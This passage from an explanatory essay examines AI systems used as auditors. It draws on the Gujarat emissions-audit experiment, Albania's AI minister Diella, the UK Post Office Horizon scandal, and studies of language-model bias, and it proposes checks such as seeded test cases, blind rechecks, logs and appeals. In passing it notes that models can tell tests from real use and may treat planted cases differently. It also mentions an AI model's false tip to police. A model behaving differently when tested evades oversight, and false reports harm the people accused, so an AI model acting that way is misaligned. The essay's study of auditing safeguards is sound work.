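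The colleges also took readings at some of the factories still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges' readings put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but chance wouldn't put so many of the auditors' readings just below the limit.

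Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

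False reporting didn't stop altogether, and the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. The regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

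The company selling an AI auditor needs to please its clients, even though the model doesn't. If a police department chooses its own software and can cancel the contract, the company has a reason to raise the threshold for flags until the department is comfortable. This would be easier than inventing air samples, since it may only require changing one number. If the Gujarat rules are a guide, someone other than the audited institution should choose the company, pay it the same amount whatever it finds, and recheck a sample of its work.

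*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looks for similar lessons in other kinds of auditing. When drivers can choose who tests their car's emissions, they favour lenient testers. Testing stations with more chances to sell other services to drivers also pass more cars that should fail. Both findings probably apply to AI companies. A company that sells a hospital its records system as well as an AI auditor has more to lose by annoying the hospital's managers.

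In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. This finding applies less directly to AI because a model doesn't make friends with the staff it audits, although its developers may adjust it each time a long-standing client complains. Some industries rotate auditors to prevent such familiarity, but the evidence that this helps is mixed because a new auditor has to learn how the client works. If one AI auditor replaces another and the number of flags falls, it is hard to tell whether the staff have improved or the new model is less strict.

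Independence also requires access to confidential information. Raji and colleagues found that every audit scheme they surveyed gave auditors some way to see it. They also cite a study of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose audits missed major violations partly because managers screened the documents and interviews in advance. An AI auditor that reads only the files a manager uploads has the same weakness, however many files it can read.

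### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Its main job is to oversee public tenders by assessing each bid independently and objectively, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", as Shehu reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026).

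Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it and also runs the state's databases and digital systems. Tirana Times describes AKSHI as an office under the prime minister's authority.

In December 2025, a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of rigging the agency's own tenders as members of a criminal group. They also accuse members of the group of using threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw complaints, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

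No court has found that any of this happened. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials but hadn't indicted them, and that the suspect tenders didn't cover Diella's development. In October the former director was still under investigation but only had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

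Diella's powers have so far fallen well short of those announced. In February 2026 Shehu wrote that it was technically still a chatbot. In August, IntelliNews reported that the government had promised to make Diella's decisions auditable but hadn't fully explained how it would oversee tenders. The government's planned date for using AI in public purchasing has also been unclear. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government announcement, sets a target of autumn of the following year, while Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) reported in October that the economy minister expected to start that same autumn.

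On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new central purchasing system in which AI will analyse risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Diella introduced it in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reports. But the government now says that technology will support each step while people make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. As of early December, there was no public evidence that Diella had assessed any bids.

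The arrangement would be poor even if everyone under investigation were innocent. The agency that built Diella, the system meant to check the government's contracts, answers to the prime minister and awards large contracts of its own. A company or ministry that lost a dispute with Diella would have little reason to think the system neutral.

Impartial scoring of bids might also have missed the alleged corruption. Prosecutors suspect that officials wrote the criteria for some tenders to favour particular companies. A program that applied those criteria perfectly would still choose the favoured company. It also could not use a complaint that a frightened competitor had withdrawn. An auditor would need to examine how officials wrote the criteria and why competitors dropped complaints. It would also need permission to report on the agency that runs it.

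### When courts trust the computer

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when people treat a system's records as proof. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software made by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. Independent sub-postmasters ran most of these branches and had to repay any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster of theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, most of them by the Post Office itself.

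The shortfalls Horizon reported worked like flags, although Horizon wasn't AI and didn't audit decisions. Each was a good reason to look for an explanation, which might have been theft, a typing mistake or a software fault. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that faults could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts from a distance.

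The base-rate problem affects accounting software too. If 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall only once in every 10,000 accounts, it will still create about 14 a year.

The law made such mistakes harder to expose. From 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters rarely had such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the data. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, phoned the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him anyway for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, lost in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

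The Post Office eventually hired an outside firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate, but as in Gujarat, the organisation being investigated could dismiss the investigators. In 2013 the firm reported no evidence of system-wide problems but described two defects that had affected 76 branches. It became more critical as it continued investigating, and the Post Office ended its contract in 2015.

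In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 people, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by law. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. A similar presumption would be even riskier for a language model, because nobody can fully trace how it reached a conclusion about a judge or a doctor, whereas an expert can inspect the fixed rules that an accounting program follows.

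### How models treat human judgment

An AI auditor may also be biased against people. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, asked ChatGPT-4 to combine two forecasts into one. They labelled each forecast as coming from a human, a machine-learning algorithm or an unknown source. In each round, the model also saw how accurate both sources had been in the previous one.

The researchers measured the weight the model gave each forecast by how close the model's final answer was to it. For example, if a human predicts 10, an algorithm predicts 20 and the model answers 16, the human's forecast has a weight of 40% and the algorithm's 60%.

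When both sources were equally inaccurate, a forecast labelled as human received about 1.5 percentage points less weight than one with no known source. The algorithm label made no significant difference. The gap for the human label was about 1.2 points when both sources were fairly accurate, and reached 2.5 points when the human source was less accurate and came second. These differences are small compared with the weight of about 60% given to an unlabelled source that had made no error in the previous round.

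Feng and colleagues conclude that the model also penalized human errors more heavily than algorithmic ones, but their figures don't support this well. In the experiment with equally inaccurate sources, each additional unit of error reduced the human's weight by 0.29 points and the algorithm's by 0.30. The evidence therefore points to a slight bias against anything labelled human, not a harsher penalty for human mistakes. It also comes from one older model making forecasts, so current models auditing real decisions may behave differently.

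When both sources were inaccurate, the model gave the human less weight but reported about the same trust in each. An auditor's owner therefore can't detect its bias by asking it. A better test is to give it several hundred files twice each, attributing the decision to a clerk one time and to a program the other, and compare what it flags. Removing any mention of who made the decision would be even better, though the writing may reveal it.

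Language models can also favour their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models rated their own summaries more highly than human readers did, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. If a model audits an office where half the caseworkers use it to draft their files, the other half may get more flags for equally good work.

### Checking the auditor's work

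The EU's AI Act requires testing, logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate workers, but many AI auditors may not have to meet these requirements. The Act makes an exception for some systems that only detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from those patterns, and don't replace or influence the decisions without proper human review. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so a program that scores each magistrate would probably count as high-risk, while one that studies the whole court might not. The requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

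Suppose the auditor catches 45 of 50 *seeded test cases*, which are files with known faults planted among real ones. Its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, so a serious test needs several hundred cases. The tester should also plant sound decisions that look odd to check for false alarms, because a program that flagged every file would catch every fault.

Seeded cases reveal only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. The auditor may also treat seeded cases differently from real files. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often tell a test from real use, though not as well as people could. It therefore helps to change one fact in a real file instead of inventing a whole case. The vendor shouldn't see the planted files in advance, since it could adjust the program to catch only those faults. The AI Act requires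 developers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but it doesn't require anyone to keep planting faults once a system is in use.

A second AI auditor from a different developer can catch some of what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10% of improper decisions, so the first misses 100 out of 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss about ten of those 100. If both lack the same information, the second will miss more of them, perhaps half.

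Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one widely used set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Agreement between two AI auditors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement is more useful because a person can then read the files they disagree on. The AI Act doesn't require a second AI auditor, and neither do the Government Auditing Standards, the rules for auditors of US public spending.

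*Blind rechecks* use reviewers who don't know what the program concluded. An institution can remove the flags from 100 flagged files and mix those files with 100 unflagged ones. If the reviewers find fault with 40 of the flagged files and 10 of the rest, the flags carry some information. Suppose a second group sees the flags and finds fault with 70 of the flagged files. The extra 30 are probably a response to the flags rather than the files' contents, so comparing the two groups' results also measures automation bias.

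Reviewers from the same institution may share its bad habits and so clear decisions the auditor was right to flag. Gujarat avoided this by using colleges that never audited those factories themselves. Reading full files is also expensive, so institutions may be tempted to show reviewers the program's summary instead, which keeps them from judging the case independently. The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm certain matches made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on them. Both people know what the system concluded, so the check isn't blind.

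Logs should record the model's version, its exact instructions, the files it read, its output and what people did next. Without the instructions, nobody could reproduce a result like the count of feminist courses in Texas, which changed with each rewording. *Government Auditing Standards* similarly requires human auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand it.

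A log helps only if someone reads it and the right people can obtain it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fujitsu kept detailed records of what happened in each branch, but in many of the cases that reached the Court of Appeal, the Post Office hadn't obtained or disclosed them. Logs can also be deleted before they're needed. The AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster convicted in 2010 over a £74,000 shortfall, didn't clear her name until 2021. If a log includes the model's explanation of why it flagged something, that explanation may be no more reliable than the trust scores in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

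A *right of reply* lets the people being audited respond before anyone acts on a finding. It is the easiest way to learn things the auditor doesn't know, such as that a prisoner made a threat during a parole hearing. Government Auditing Standards require auditors to seek the views of responsible officials and include them in the report. An AI auditor could follow the same rule by attaching a judge's explanation to every flag that goes to the judge's superior.

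An *appeal* goes further because somebody else decides who is right. European data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The rule may not apply when a person reviews the AI's flag, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

Horizon shows that a right to defend oneself is little use without access to the evidence. The allegations in Albania suggest that a right to appeal also doesn't help people who are too frightened to use it. Even a well-run appeal system reveals only some of the auditor's mistakes, because doctors will contest mistaken flags but won't complain about errors the program overlooked. If an institution adjusts its auditor only in response to appeals, the program will tend to flag less and less.

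### Where the checking can stop

Every check needs someone to check it. Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, a commentary on using AI systems to examine one another, calls this the infinite regress problem and concludes that humans must make the final judgment. But people may be wrong too, as they were about Horizon.

Cost isn't the main difficulty. If each group of checkers repeats a fifth of the work of the group below it, at the same cost per case, the first group adds 20% to the cost of the audit, the second 4% and the third 0.8%. Even an endless series would add only 25%. A few layers may also be worthwhile. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that accounting firms produce better audits when the American board that oversees them can inspect their work. Government Auditing Standards require audit organisations to have outside reviewers examine their work at least once every three years.

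More layers of review don't help if every reviewer relies on the same faulty record. Ten reviewers who all read Horizon's accounts would have agreed that money was missing. Somebody has to compare the auditor's conclusion with evidence that neither the auditor nor the audited produced. In Gujarat, that evidence was a new air sample from the chimney. For a branch shortfall, it might have been records from banks and customers. For a contract audit, it could be a visit to see whether the builder mended the roof.

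Some audit questions, such as whether a parole board gave enough weight to remorse or whether a university course was neutral, can't be settled by a physical measurement. Additional checkers can still establish whether the auditor read the file correctly and applied the same standard to everyone. If they disagree about the standard itself, another model won't resolve the disagreement, and the institution has to explain its choice of standard to people who can overrule it.
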